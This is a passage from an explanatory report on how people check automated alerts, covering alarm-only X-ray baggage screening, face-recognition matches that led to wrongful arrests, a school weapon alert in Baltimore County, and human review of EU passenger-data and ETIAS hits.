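Viewing every image with the alarms marked catches the most weapons of the three, but the extra six points come from viewing the unflagged bags, which takes 125 hours at five seconds an image and catches 0.6 of a weapon. Screeners miss three times as many, 1.8 weapons, by wrongly clearing true alarms. In the fourth row, the screener therefore no longer decides what to do about an alarm, and staff search every flagged bag. This assumes that a search always finds the weapon, and it means searching 10,008 bags, nearly all of them harmless.

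If a better detector flagged 99 per cent of weapons, viewing the unflagged bags would catch an average of only 0.06 weapons per 100,000 bags, and an airport could reasonably use the 125 hours for something else. The figures for a real checkpoint depend on its detector and staff, and on how well people spot something they almost never see.

### Why screeners miss rare weapons

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that people miss a far larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a mock baggage task, cutting the share of images with a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent raised the miss rate fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The problem also affects experienced searchers, including US airport screeners and trained radiologists, according to findings cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

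Part of the explanation is that people come to expect no threat. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on how screeners look at images, reports that when targets become rare, people become less willing to report one. Their hit rate and false alarm rate both fall. They also look at fewer of the objects in each image and decide faster that it is harmless. A screener who has just passed 500 harmless bags expects the next one to be harmless, and is nearly always right, so she stops looking sooner.

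Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was interrupting the normal work with bursts of images in which targets were common and telling people whether they had answered correctly. This also increased false alarms. An airport therefore can't assume that a second screener or a few more seconds per bag will solve the problem.

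Alarm-only viewing makes targets more common among the images screeners see, but not by enough to matter much. In the invented example, weapons appear in 0.01 per cent of all bags and 0.09 per cent of flagged bags. Both are far below the 1 per cent at which the miss rate had already quadrupled. The unflagged bags contain a single weapon among 89,992, so screeners may find fewer than the assumed 60 per cent of such weapons.

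### When most alarms are false

A detector could help by drawing attention to the few images that matter, but people who hear many false alarms start to ignore the true ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested it with 122 airport screeners in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*. Each screener examined simulated cabin bags using one of three explosives detectors.

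| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that were true | Alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Typical detector, used on a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners accepted alarms about as often as the alarms were true. This avoids mistakes only if they accept the right ones. If 30 of 100 alarms are true, a screener who accepts 30 must pick those same 30. Screeners often could not pick out the true alarms for bare explosives. Those using the typical detector ignored about half of them, so screener and detector together caught fewer bare explosives than the detector flagged by itself.

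The screeners' judgement was useful whenever the image contained something they could recognise. They accepted correct alarms more often than false ones, and they cleared most of the false alarms, so the detector with a 20 per cent false alarm rate led to about as many needless searches as those with a 5 per cent rate. They also found between 79 and 88 per cent of complete bombs, even when the detector flagged only 21 per cent.

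The cry-wolf effect could be stronger at a real checkpoint. CASRA estimates that only 1 to 2 per cent of images there contain explosives, including the simulated ones used in tests. If the typical detector flagged these images at its usual rate, only 4 to 8 per cent of its alarms would be true, compared with 30 per cent in the experiment. Screeners' acceptance of alarms might not fall in exact proportion, but a screener who has learned that at least nine in ten alarms are false has little reason to take the next one seriously.

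One way to avoid the effect is to stop asking screeners to judge explosives alarms. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with screeners at two international airports. The experiments compared screening without a detector, screening with a detector whose alarms the screener could dismiss, and an "automated decision" that sent every bag that set off an alarm to be searched. The automated decision gave the best detection and only slightly more false alarms.

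CASRA reports that most countries with explosives detectors for cabin bags already use them this way. Where screeners still resolve alarms on screen, it recommends telling them to send every alarmed bag for a search if fewer than half of the alarms are true. Searching every alarmed bag is impractical if that means searching 20 per cent of all bags, but simulations suggest that checkpoints could search 5 per cent without extra staff. The false alarm rates of CT-based detectors may now be low enough to make this practical.

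Requiring screeners to open every bag that sets off an alarm takes a decision away from them, but it improves the check, and an alarm is reason enough to open a bag.

### A frame in the wrong place

A false alarm can also distract a screener from a real weapon elsewhere in the same bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with 112 professional screeners and analysed results from 99. All used a simulated explosives detector with a hit rate of 75 per cent and a false alarm rate of 7 per cent.

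The detector made the same number of errors in each of three groups, but its false alarms occurred in different kinds of bags. In one group, they all occurred in bags with no weapon. In another, they all marked harmless objects in bags that also held a gun or a knife. The third group had equal numbers of both kinds of false alarm.

Screeners missed more knives when some of the detector's frames were misplaced, a difference of about 8 percentage points between groups. The effect on guns, which are easier to spot, was less clear. Screeners may have stopped searching too early, once they had correctly decided that the framed object was harmless. They recognised many of the wrong alarms, so they were not simply trusting the detector. A warning against automation bias would do little to help a screener who rejects a wrong alarm and then stops looking.

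Nearly a quarter of the images in this experiment contained a weapon or a bomb. Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced frames to do more harm in real work, where targets are much rarer.

Their results also suggest how much screeners add by viewing images without alarms. The detector flagged 75 per cent of the bombs, but the groups found between 90 and 93 per cent. Even if screeners accepted every correct alarm, they found at least 15 of the 25 bombs in every hundred that the detector missed, or 60 per cent. This contribution would be lost if screeners viewed only images with alarms. The rate at a checkpoint is probably lower, because these were complete bombs and targets were common.

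Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend searching every bag that triggers an explosives alarm, while screeners continue to inspect images for guns, knives and bombs. The last row of the invented example shows this arrangement. If screeners view only the images that trigger an alarm, they miss the images where these experiments suggest they help. If they may also dismiss explosives alarms, they are left with the task they did worst.

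The case for alarm-only viewing is stronger for guns and knives than for explosives, because screeners can check an alarm about shape for themselves. It also gets stronger as detectors miss fewer items. The detectors in these experiments are older than the ones now entering service, so an airport should test a new system before applying the 60 per cent figure to it.

### Alarm-only viewing reaches airports

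In 2022, CASRA's *News & Newsletter* described how airports might one day combine explosives detection with prohibited-item detection to clear at least some cabin bags without human inspection. In January 2026, the European programme certified the first prohibited-item detector, software from the company SeeTrue.

The certification of Smiths Detection's software in April drew attention to alarm-only viewing. ECAC (2026) dates its entry for the software to 10 April, and Smiths Detection (2026) announced that the decision "clears the way for alarm-only screening". The company says operators can now skip routine image review and focus on bags that need intervention. The software already had national approvals in the Netherlands and Germany. Passenger Terminal Today's *Smiths Detection wins ENAC certification for APIDS on Hi-Scan 6040 CTiX* reports that Italy's civil aviation authority certified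 it in July for use with two more types of tray at all Italian airports.

Certification confirms that a detector meets a performance standard with particular equipment. SeeTrue's entry specifies the scanners, software version and trays, which guards against unnoticed updates, a concern judges have about their own tools. But certifying the detector does not establish that screeners who view only the images that trigger an alarm catch as many weapons as screeners who view every image. Establishing that requires testing the two arrangements against each other.

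SeeTrue (2026), which supplies the software, says that airports already using it for alarm-only viewing have seen "immediate gains in throughput and operational efficiency". It gives no figures for this, and the claim concerns speed, which could also increase if a checkpoint missed more prohibited items.

There is little independent evidence on alarm-only viewing. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* compared three arrangements in a simulated subway baggage search. Participants saw every image with a simple "danger" or "safe" label, every image with a graded warning, or only the images labelled dangerous (alarm-only viewing). The researchers analysed results from 18 people, six at each of three levels of detector reliability. At 90 per cent reliability, participants said they were most willing to rely on alarm-only viewing. But the researchers compared people's ability to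 tell dangerous bags from safe ones only in the two arrangements where they saw every image, so the study doesn't show whether alarm-only viewing catches more weapons.

Official statements about human control can also omit the bags that software doesn't flag. At Frankfurt Airport, more than 50 CT scanners now use software to detect prohibited items. Passenger Terminal Today's *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* reports that security staff make the final decision on how to deal with the items the software detects. That would be true whether or not staff also viewed the images that triggered no alarm.

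The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is expanding automated detection so that officers can "focus on alarmed bags", according to ICAO's *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper that the United States presented to aviation directors from the region. The paper says that the TSA keeps human oversight for "complex or ambiguous situations" and that its staff use AI to support their expertise, not replace it.

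A policy could meet both conditions and still release unflagged bags without an officer seeing the scans, because a bag that triggers no alarm will not look complex or ambiguous to anyone. In the Las Vegas trial, by contrast, officers still had to review every scan. Someone assessing a US checkpoint should check whether that requirement still applies there.

Other American sources also stress the human role but don't settle this question. *AI in Airport Security* (Holden, Lane and colleagues, 2026), a guidebook funded by the Federal Aviation Administration, lists human-in-the-loop oversight among the ways to reduce the risks of AI. Ortyl, an engineer at the equipment supplier Leidos, writes in *AI-Based Algorithms Elevate Airport Security Screening* that people "remain central to the adjudication process". However, they may have nothing to adjudicate when there is no alarm.

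### Testing with projected images

Threat image projection measures screeners' performance by adding recorded images of weapons to the scans of real bags. Together with covert tests, it also raises the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2 to 4 per cent, which gives screeners a reason to keep looking. Screeners also receive feedback, as they did in the one remedy that worked for Wolfe and colleagues. But that remedy used bursts in which targets were common, and at 4 per cent they are still rare. An airport could try short sessions with many more test images, provided it also checked whether needless searches increased.

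Test images are a slow way to assess one person. If a screener finds 40 of 50 test weapons, her true hit rate could plausibly be between 67 and 89 per cent. If 2 per cent of images contain test weapons, she has to view 2,500 images to see 50 of them. Pooling a team's results gives a reliable figure for the team much sooner.

When screeners see only the bags that the detector flags, a test image measures whether a screener would accept an alarm, but not whether the detector would have raised one. If she finds 80 per cent of test weapons and the detector flags 90 per cent of real ones, the checkpoint catches 72 per cent, so reporting only her score would make it look safer than it is. Staff can test the detector and screener together by sending a physical weapon through in a real bag.

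If every weapon in the test images is inside a red frame, a screener can score well by looking only at the frames. Some test images should have a frame around a harmless object and a knife elsewhere in the bag, because Huegli and colleagues found that screeners did worse in that case.

### Shifts, training and the hard cases

European rules limit screeners to about 20 minutes of continuous image viewing, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2023) describes a study in which officers viewed images in a remote screening room for up to an hour. The results suggested that 30 to 40 minutes is feasible if officers can stop early when their concentration fades. That condition is important because an officer who needs a supervisor's permission to stop may carry on after losing concentration. The finding may also not hold at the checkpoint, where screeners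 have to cope with noise and social stress from passengers, as Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues point out in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*.

A time limit on screening allows a different workload when screeners view only alarms. Suppose a lane scans a bag every ten seconds and the detector flags one in ten. A screener who views every image sees 120 in 20 minutes, while one who views only alarms sees 12 and spends most of her time waiting. If the airport sends her the alarms from ten lanes, she sees 120 images again, but she must judge a flagged item in every one. Regulators did not set the limit for either of these alarm-only jobs, so an airport would need to study fatigue again.

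In *Improving Security Training Through Real-World Image Interpretation*, Simpson expects "long periods of low engagement, punctuated by high-consequence decision-making" when only uncertain images reach a person. She thinks standard breaks often fail to address the real mental load of this work. Simpson is a behavioural psychologist at Smiths Detection, which sells both alarm-only systems and training. The company benefits if airports decide they need more training, but her warning also points out a drawback of its main product.

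Screeners might also lose skill, or never acquire it. Someone who views hundreds of ordinary bags a day learns what chargers, shoes and tins of food look like from odd angles, which helps her notice what does not belong. Under alarm-only viewing, she would mostly see ordinary objects that trigger false alarms, so she might become very good at recognising those but worse at searching a whole image. This is plausible, but the experiments described here did not follow screeners for long enough to test it.

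Hättenschwiler and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Experienced screeners were good at finding complete bombs without a detector and needed its help only for bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job benefited substantially from the detector for both. If the experienced screeners became good by viewing every image for years, viewing only the images that trigger an alarm would take away that practice. But the groups came from different airports and differed in their familiarity with automation, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

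Training could replace some of the lost practice. CASRA, which has its own training software, says the most effective training adapts to the individual and uses a large, representative library of images. Where screeners view only the images the detector flags, that library would also need many unflagged bags, including some with weapons the detector missed. Otherwise an airport would have no one ready to view every image if the detector failed.

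An airport could also keep sending screeners a random sample of unflagged bags. In the invented example, viewing 5 per cent of them would add about 4,500 images, which would take six and a quarter hours at five seconds each. The sample would almost never contain a real weapon, so it would add very little security directly, but it would keep screeners in practice at searching a whole image. The airport could also hide test weapons in the sample to check whether screeners still find what the detector misses.

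## Acting on face matches, weapon alerts and passenger-data hits

When a bag sets off an alarm, staff search it and learn within minutes whether the alarm was right. An alert about a person can't be checked so easily. Officers may stop or handcuff the person, or hold them overnight, before anyone finds out that the system was wrong, so police forces, schools and border authorities have a reviewer check the alert before anyone responds. The reviewer may still confirm a wrong match because the two faces look alike. Police may also act on an alert that the reviewer has correctly rejected, as happened at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025.

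An alert can also be correct without justifying an arrest. At Manchester's Caribbean Carnival in August 2026, live face recognition raised 34 alerts, which led to 11 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*. Other alerts were for a missing child and for registered sex offenders, whose conditions police checked. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether the system has identified the right person and, separately, what a correct match entitles police to do.

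### Why a face search returns lookalikes

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and measures how close two sets are. A border gate uses it to compare a traveller with their passport photo, while a search compares one image with every face in a database and returns a *candidate list* of the closest faces, ranked by similarity. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes how the Australian Passport Office runs such a search on new applications. Staff check the list for a face that matches the applicant's, which could be a sign of fraud.

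Unless someone has set a minimum score, the software returns a list whether or not the right person is in the database. If police search custody photographs for a burglar who has never been arrested, they still get a list, and everyone on it is innocent of the burglary. Because the software picks people who look like the burglar, telling them apart from him is much harder than telling two random strangers apart. For this reason, *Selecting police super-recognisers* used face recognition to choose the wrong faces for its tests.

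A larger database makes the problem worse. Suppose one person in 100,000 resembles the burglar closely enough to fool a careful reviewer. A database of 10,000 faces would probably contain no such person, but one of 10 million would contain about 100, and the software would put them near the top of the list. Police still have reason to want the larger database, since the burglar himself is more likely to be in it, but they should expect its mistakes to be more convincing.

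### How well people check a match

People are poor at matching unfamiliar faces. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites error rates of up to 20 per cent even with high-quality photographs taken in uniform lighting. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the fraudulent photographs, and in a second test they did no better than students.

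Candidate lists are harder still to judge. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists that an algorithm drew from a large database of passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60 per cent of the lists for children. Again, passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

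These studies are more than ten years old, and software has improved a great deal since. If the person being sought is in the database, he is now more likely to be at the top of the list. If he isn't, better software can also find closer lookalikes, so the old results still give reason to worry about reviewers' mistakes.

Choosing reviewers carefully helps, but even the best reviewers make mistakes. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, super-recognisers (people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces) scored 76 per cent on a candidate-list test, compared with 69 per cent for forensic examiners and 46 per cent for students. The study included only seven super-recognisers, so the difference between them and the examiners could easily be due to chance.

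Some passport officers in the 2014 study were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to how long they had done the job or how much training they had received. To find reviewers this accurate, a police force would need to test them on faces with known answers.

How reviewers express doubt also matters. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* that examiners used all of a seven-point scale from "different" to "same", while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers. If an investigator hears that a match is only slightly more likely than not, she knows to look for better evidence. She can't tell how doubtful the reviewer was from a form that offers only "match" and "no match".

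### When the reviewer has already seen an answer

A reviewer usually knows what the software concluded before looking at the faces. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment with a fictitious algorithm that labelled 60 per cent of the pairs correctly and 20 per cent incorrectly, and was undecided about the rest. People were more accurate when the algorithm's label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even when the researchers had told them to ignore the labels.

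In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were, and showed some of them an earlier decision about each pair. The earlier decision shifted the ratings modestly, whether volunteers thought it came from a computer or a person. Volunteers could still distinguish matching pairs from non-matching ones just as well, but the earlier decision changed how much similarity they required before they considered two faces the same.

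This suggests that telling reviewers to look more carefully won't solve the problem, because they may already be doing so. The AI Act requires two reviewers for certain matches, and this result is also a reason to keep them from hearing each other's verdicts.

The algorithm's influence grows when police most need an independent opinion. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied more on the algorithm when masks made faces harder to compare. In the more recent experiment on time pressure, people also relied on it more when they had to hurry. Both conditions apply when an officer has to judge a partly covered face before the person walks out of sight.

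Reviewers arguably ought to follow software that is more accurate than they are. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* notes that modern systems are often much more accurate than the average person. Suppose the software is wrong about 2 pairs of faces in 100, and a reviewer working alone is wrong about 20. If she imposes her own answer whenever they disagree, the final decisions contain 20 errors, and if she always defers, they contain 2. She improves on the software only if she can correct some of its 2 mistakes without adding as many of her own. The studies reviewed in the paper suggest that people and algorithms working together fall well short of this, though the paper's own experiment found that software helped people catch rare mismatches.

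Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, found a more promising way to combine human judgement with face recognition software. They had people rate 20 difficult pairs of faces without seeing any algorithm's score, then combined each person's ratings with the scores. One forensic examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. The examiner's opinion was valuable because the software had not influenced it, and a police force would lose much of that benefit by showing the examiner the score first. The method also needs trained examiners, because an untrained officer's guess would add much less.

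### From a face match to a criminal charge

In October 2018 a thief took five watches from a shop in Detroit. In March 2019 the Michigan State Police ran a still from the security video through face recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. In their report, they warned the Detroit police that the result was only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest.

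A detective then showed a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had not been in the shop during the theft and knew the thief only from the video. She picked Williams, a magistrate approved a warrant, and in January 2020 police arrested him outside his home in front of his family. They held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors charged him with theft and dropped the case about two weeks later.

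The police had a computer match and a witness, but both identifications relied on the same video. The software had picked the man in its database who looked like the thief, and the contractor then did the same with the line-up. If the software had found a lookalike, she was likely to choose him too.

Invented figures can show how little such a witness adds. Suppose that of 100 face matches, 60 are correct and 40 are lookalikes. Witnesses who have seen only the video pick out 95 per cent of the offenders and 80 per cent of the lookalikes. That leaves 57 offenders and 32 lookalikes, so the chance that a suspect they pick out is guilty is 64 per cent, up from 60 per cent before. Suppose police instead check phone records, which place 90 per cent of the offenders near the scene but only 2 per cent of the lookalikes. A suspect whose phone was near the scene is almost 99 per cent likely to be the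 offender.

No evidence of the second kind linked Williams to the shop. He had posted a video online from his car around the time of the theft, and the police had about ten months between the face match and the arrest to ask him where he had been.

Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to new rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result, or solely on a witness picking that person from a line-up held directly after the search. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they hold such a line-up. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used it to obtain an arrest warrant. The line-up rule is the most useful, because a warning against relying on the software alone had already failed when police followed a search with a line-up.

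### Ten hours in custody

British police run more than 25,000 searches of recorded images a month, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). They compare pictures from CCTV, phones and doorbells with a national database of custody photographs. In January 2026 one of these searches linked Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, to a burglary about 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he says he has never visited. Police arrested and handcuffed him, then held him for nearly ten hours before releasing him.

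Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that, according to Thames Valley Police, officers made their own visual assessment of the match before the arrest. The force also acknowledged in a letter to Choudhury that bias in the technology may have led to his arrest. He is claiming damages from the two forces involved.

The visual assessment was a second opinion on whether the two faces looked alike, so it could not make up for a lack of other evidence. A record of where Choudhury had been that day could have provided such evidence. The burglary was already over, so checking would have required little more than an officer's time.

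### Live alerts on British streets

Live face recognition makes the reviewer's job easier than these searches do, because police choose where to put the cameras and compare passers-by with a watchlist instead of the whole custody database. The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes an operation by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) with a watchlist of about 17,000 people, drawn mostly from custody photographs. The force does not put CCTV stills on the list because they are not accurate enough.

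When the software finds a likely match, it alerts an officer in a control van, and officers nearby approach the person. In the operation the article describes, they stopped one man, questioned him briefly and let him go because the alert concerned court restrictions, not an arrest warrant. About half an hour later, they handcuffed another man after a second alert.

The software raises an alert only if the similarity score passes a threshold. According to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, the Met and South Wales Police use 0.64, the value recommended by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Essex Police set a threshold of 55 on another company's software, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Essex paused its deployments in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, then revised its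 procedures and said it was confident the deployments could resume.

The Met says it scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and had 10 false alerts. It made 962 arrests through these deployments. If all those arrests followed correct alerts, at most about one alert in 100 was false. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on live face recognition, says no false alert has ever led to an arrest.

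These are the police's own figures, but they suggest that live alerts are far more reliable than searching a huge database with a poor image. Results vary between forces. Hampshire's police scanned 406,001 faces in a year and made 26 arrests, or one for every 15,600 faces, compared with about one for every 3,100 in London. The choice of locations and watchlists could explain the difference. Arrest counts can also include arrests that didn't result from an alert. Suffolk's police reported four arrests from three operations in August 2026, but two were made during a deployment in which the software raised no alerts.

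A false alert can do harm without an arrest. In February 2024 the Met's system matched Shaun Thompson to a photograph of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. Comparing the two faces again would hardly have helped, since brothers often look alike. What Thompson could tell the officers was new evidence, and they should have given it more weight than a computer match.

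Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court. The High Court dismissed their challenge on 21 April 2026 and found that the force's revised policy set sufficient legal limits on the technology. The government has since promised specific legislation, which the policing minister says will be part of a Police Reform Bill. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the law would create an independent body with the power to pause deployments, and would require police to show independent test results on bias by age, gender and race. For now, forces work under rules that the Home Office calls a patchwork.

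Facial recognition searches of recorded images need at least as much attention from lawmakers as live facial recognition on the street. The Information Commissioner's Office audited five police forces and found that they complied better with data protection law when using the technology live than when searching recorded images. Greater Manchester Police, for example, had no policy for using the national database. The regulator made 107 recommendations in all.

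### The alert that three people cancelled

At about 7 pm on 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice, holding a bag of crisps. Omnilert, the software the school district uses to search images from thousands of security cameras for guns, raised an alert about him.

Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The first review and the time of dispatch come from the students' lawsuit, as IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* describes it. No court has yet ruled on the students' claims.

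| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 7:04 pm | Omnilert's own monitoring staff approve the image and forward it, according to the lawsuit |
| 7:04 pm | The alert reaches school and police staff |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police liaison officer review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
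| 7:21 pm | Police send officers, according to the lawsuit |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered Allen and three other students to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them but found no gun. Afterwards, several officers looked at the picture from the alert and concluded that the object looked more like a bag, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*.

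The assigned reviewers did their job well. They had the image, the skill to interpret it and the authority to cancel the alert, and they took no more than two minutes. But their decision did not stop anyone else from acting on the image. Fifteen people had received it, ten of them in the police department. The district says staff other than the reviewers receive alerts only "for awareness purposes".

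Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how the principal missed the cancellation, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation text. The principal noticed it only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

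The students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation. If the inspector general is right, she did not know about it. In that case, writing "cancelled" across the picture would probably have stopped her, but a rule against overriding the safety office would not have, because she did not know she was overriding anything.

The police response also became more forceful as the information passed from person to person. Software had detected something that might be a gun, but by the time officers set off, they were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. According to the lawsuit, they had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also warned that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved. Nobody at the school could then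 call the officers off simply by cancelling the alert again.

Baltimore County's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to check. That fairly describes the first two minutes. But the district had set up the whole process, including who received the alerts and how, which ended with armed police being sent to a boy with a bag of crisps.

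### When nearly every alert needs no police

The inspector general found that fewer than 1 per cent of the district's alerts had required anyone to notify the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit cites this as a false positive rate of more than 99 per cent. The two are not quite the same, because an alert can be correct and still need no police response, for instance if the software spots the gun on a school police officer's belt. Still, most alerts clearly did not concern a dangerous person.

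A reviewer of weapon alerts in Baltimore County could be right about nearly every alert by cancelling them all, and a reviewer of face matches in London could be right about nearly every match by confirming them all. Both would be useless, like the risk model that never predicts reoffending. Assessors therefore need to look in particular at how reviewers handle real guns and wrong face matches.

The inspector general found no sign of racial bias in the alert and said the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part, and also doubts that the principal would have called the police about white students. Testing the software cannot resolve that second doubt, because it concerns how the principal responded to the alert.

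The district retrained its administrators and police partners that November and told administrators to take concerns directly to its safety office. The inspector general also recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and sending alerts through the Omnilert app instead of by text message so that everybody sees them in the same format. The shared format may help more than the training, because it does not depend on a worried principal remembering a procedure.

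The four students sued the district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. In a statement to WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*), Omnilert apologised for what they went through and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Omnilert is right, and it is well placed to help ensure this because its product sends both the alerts and the cancellations.

### Passenger data and individual review

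Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send passenger name records, which are booking data such as names, itineraries and payment details, to a special unit in each country. The unit automatically checks the data against police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A hit can lead to questioning or a search at the airport.

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of the system, and the EU's Court of Justice gave its judgment in June 2022 (case C-817/19). According to figures before the Court, when staff reviewed the automated check's hits from 2018 and 2019, they found that at least five out of six people had been identified by mistake.

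If staff dismissed 500 of 600 hits, they were plainly not just approving whatever the computer produced. But the figure counts only the mistakes they noticed, and some of the other 100 people may have been innocent too.

The Court let the system continue on a narrower basis and said that its suitability depends essentially on the human review working properly. Staff must review every hit individually, by non-automated means, before passing it on. They need clear, precise and objective criteria for deciding whether the hit concerns someone who may be involved in a serious offence, and whether the automated check was discriminatory. The unit must document its reviews. Authorities that receive a hit may not take action that seriously affects a person based on the automated result alone, and where appropriate they must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the computer's.

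The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria without human involvement. It reasoned that such systems can be so opaque that nobody can find out why the program flagged a particular traveller. Individual review would be pointless, because a reviewer can't check a reason she doesn't know. The same objection applies to a face search that gives a score without an explanation, although the reviewer can at least look at the faces.

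### Travel authorisation hits

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen visitors who can travel to 30 European countries without a visa. The EU planned to launch it in late 2026 but withdrew that date in August. Gulf News' *ETIAS pushed back again, Europe gives no new launch date* reported that the official website was not accepting applications. Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, wrote in mid-October that a launch in 2026 was unlikely and that the EU had announced no new date.

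ETIAS will compare each application with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If it finds nothing, it will grant the authorisation without human involvement. Most applications should take only minutes, according to austria.info's tourist information page *ETIAS*.

Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, hits go first to a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency. Its staff check whether the applicant is the person in the record. If she isn't, they remove the hit. If she is, or they remain unsure, they send the file to a national unit, which decides whether to refuse her application. When an applicant fits a risk indicator, the national unit must assess the risk she poses individually and may never refuse her automatically on that basis.

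ETIAS thus has one office confirm the applicant's identity and another decide what to do about the match. This is sensible, because someone who has just spent an hour confirming a match may be too ready to think that it matters. The second office must, however, refuse any applicant whose passport has been reported lost or stolen, or whom a country has barred from entry, so in those cases the decision depends entirely on whether the first office identified her correctly.

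Nobody can know yet how many hits will be false. Applicants will have to give their date and place of birth and their parents' first names, which should make people who share a name easier to tell apart than they are in booking data. The wait could still cause problems for someone with a common name. Applications that need more than a few minutes should get a decision within four days, but a request for more information can extend that by up to 14 days, and an interview by up to 30.

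### Confirming an alert

These cases support several rules for anyone who has to act on an alert about a person:

- Before an arrest, look for evidence that does not depend on what the suspect looks like. A second officer or a witness who agrees that the faces match is not enough.
- Have the reviewer record her own opinion before she sees a score or hears a colleague's verdict, and let her say that she cannot tell.
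- Put one office in charge of each alert. Everyone else, including the police dispatcher, should ask that office whether the alert still stands before sending anyone.
- Make a cancellation replace the original picture on every device that received it.
- Send the picture and the reviewer's doubts to the officers who respond, so that a possible gun does not become a definite one on the way.
- During a stop, listen to the person and check what she says, and let her go once the match turns out to be wrong.

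How much checking is reasonable depends on how quickly someone could get hurt. Police investigating a theft from last year can wait for phone records, but a school that may have a gunman outside has to act sooner. If the principal at Kenwood had seen a gun through her window, she would have had new evidence and been right to call the police immediately, whatever the safety office had decided about the image. But she had only the image, which three people had already cleared, and she could have learned that by phoning any of them.

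## Designing the human check and testing it

People usually do better with AI than alone, but on average the combination does worse than the better of the two alone. In Baltimore County, the reviewers judged the image correctly, but the process around them failed. In many experiments, reviewers themselves accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones. The design of the check affects how often they make these errors, and an institution can measure the error rate only by testing reviewers on cases with known answers.

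### When a person and an AI do worse together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI scored substantially higher than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

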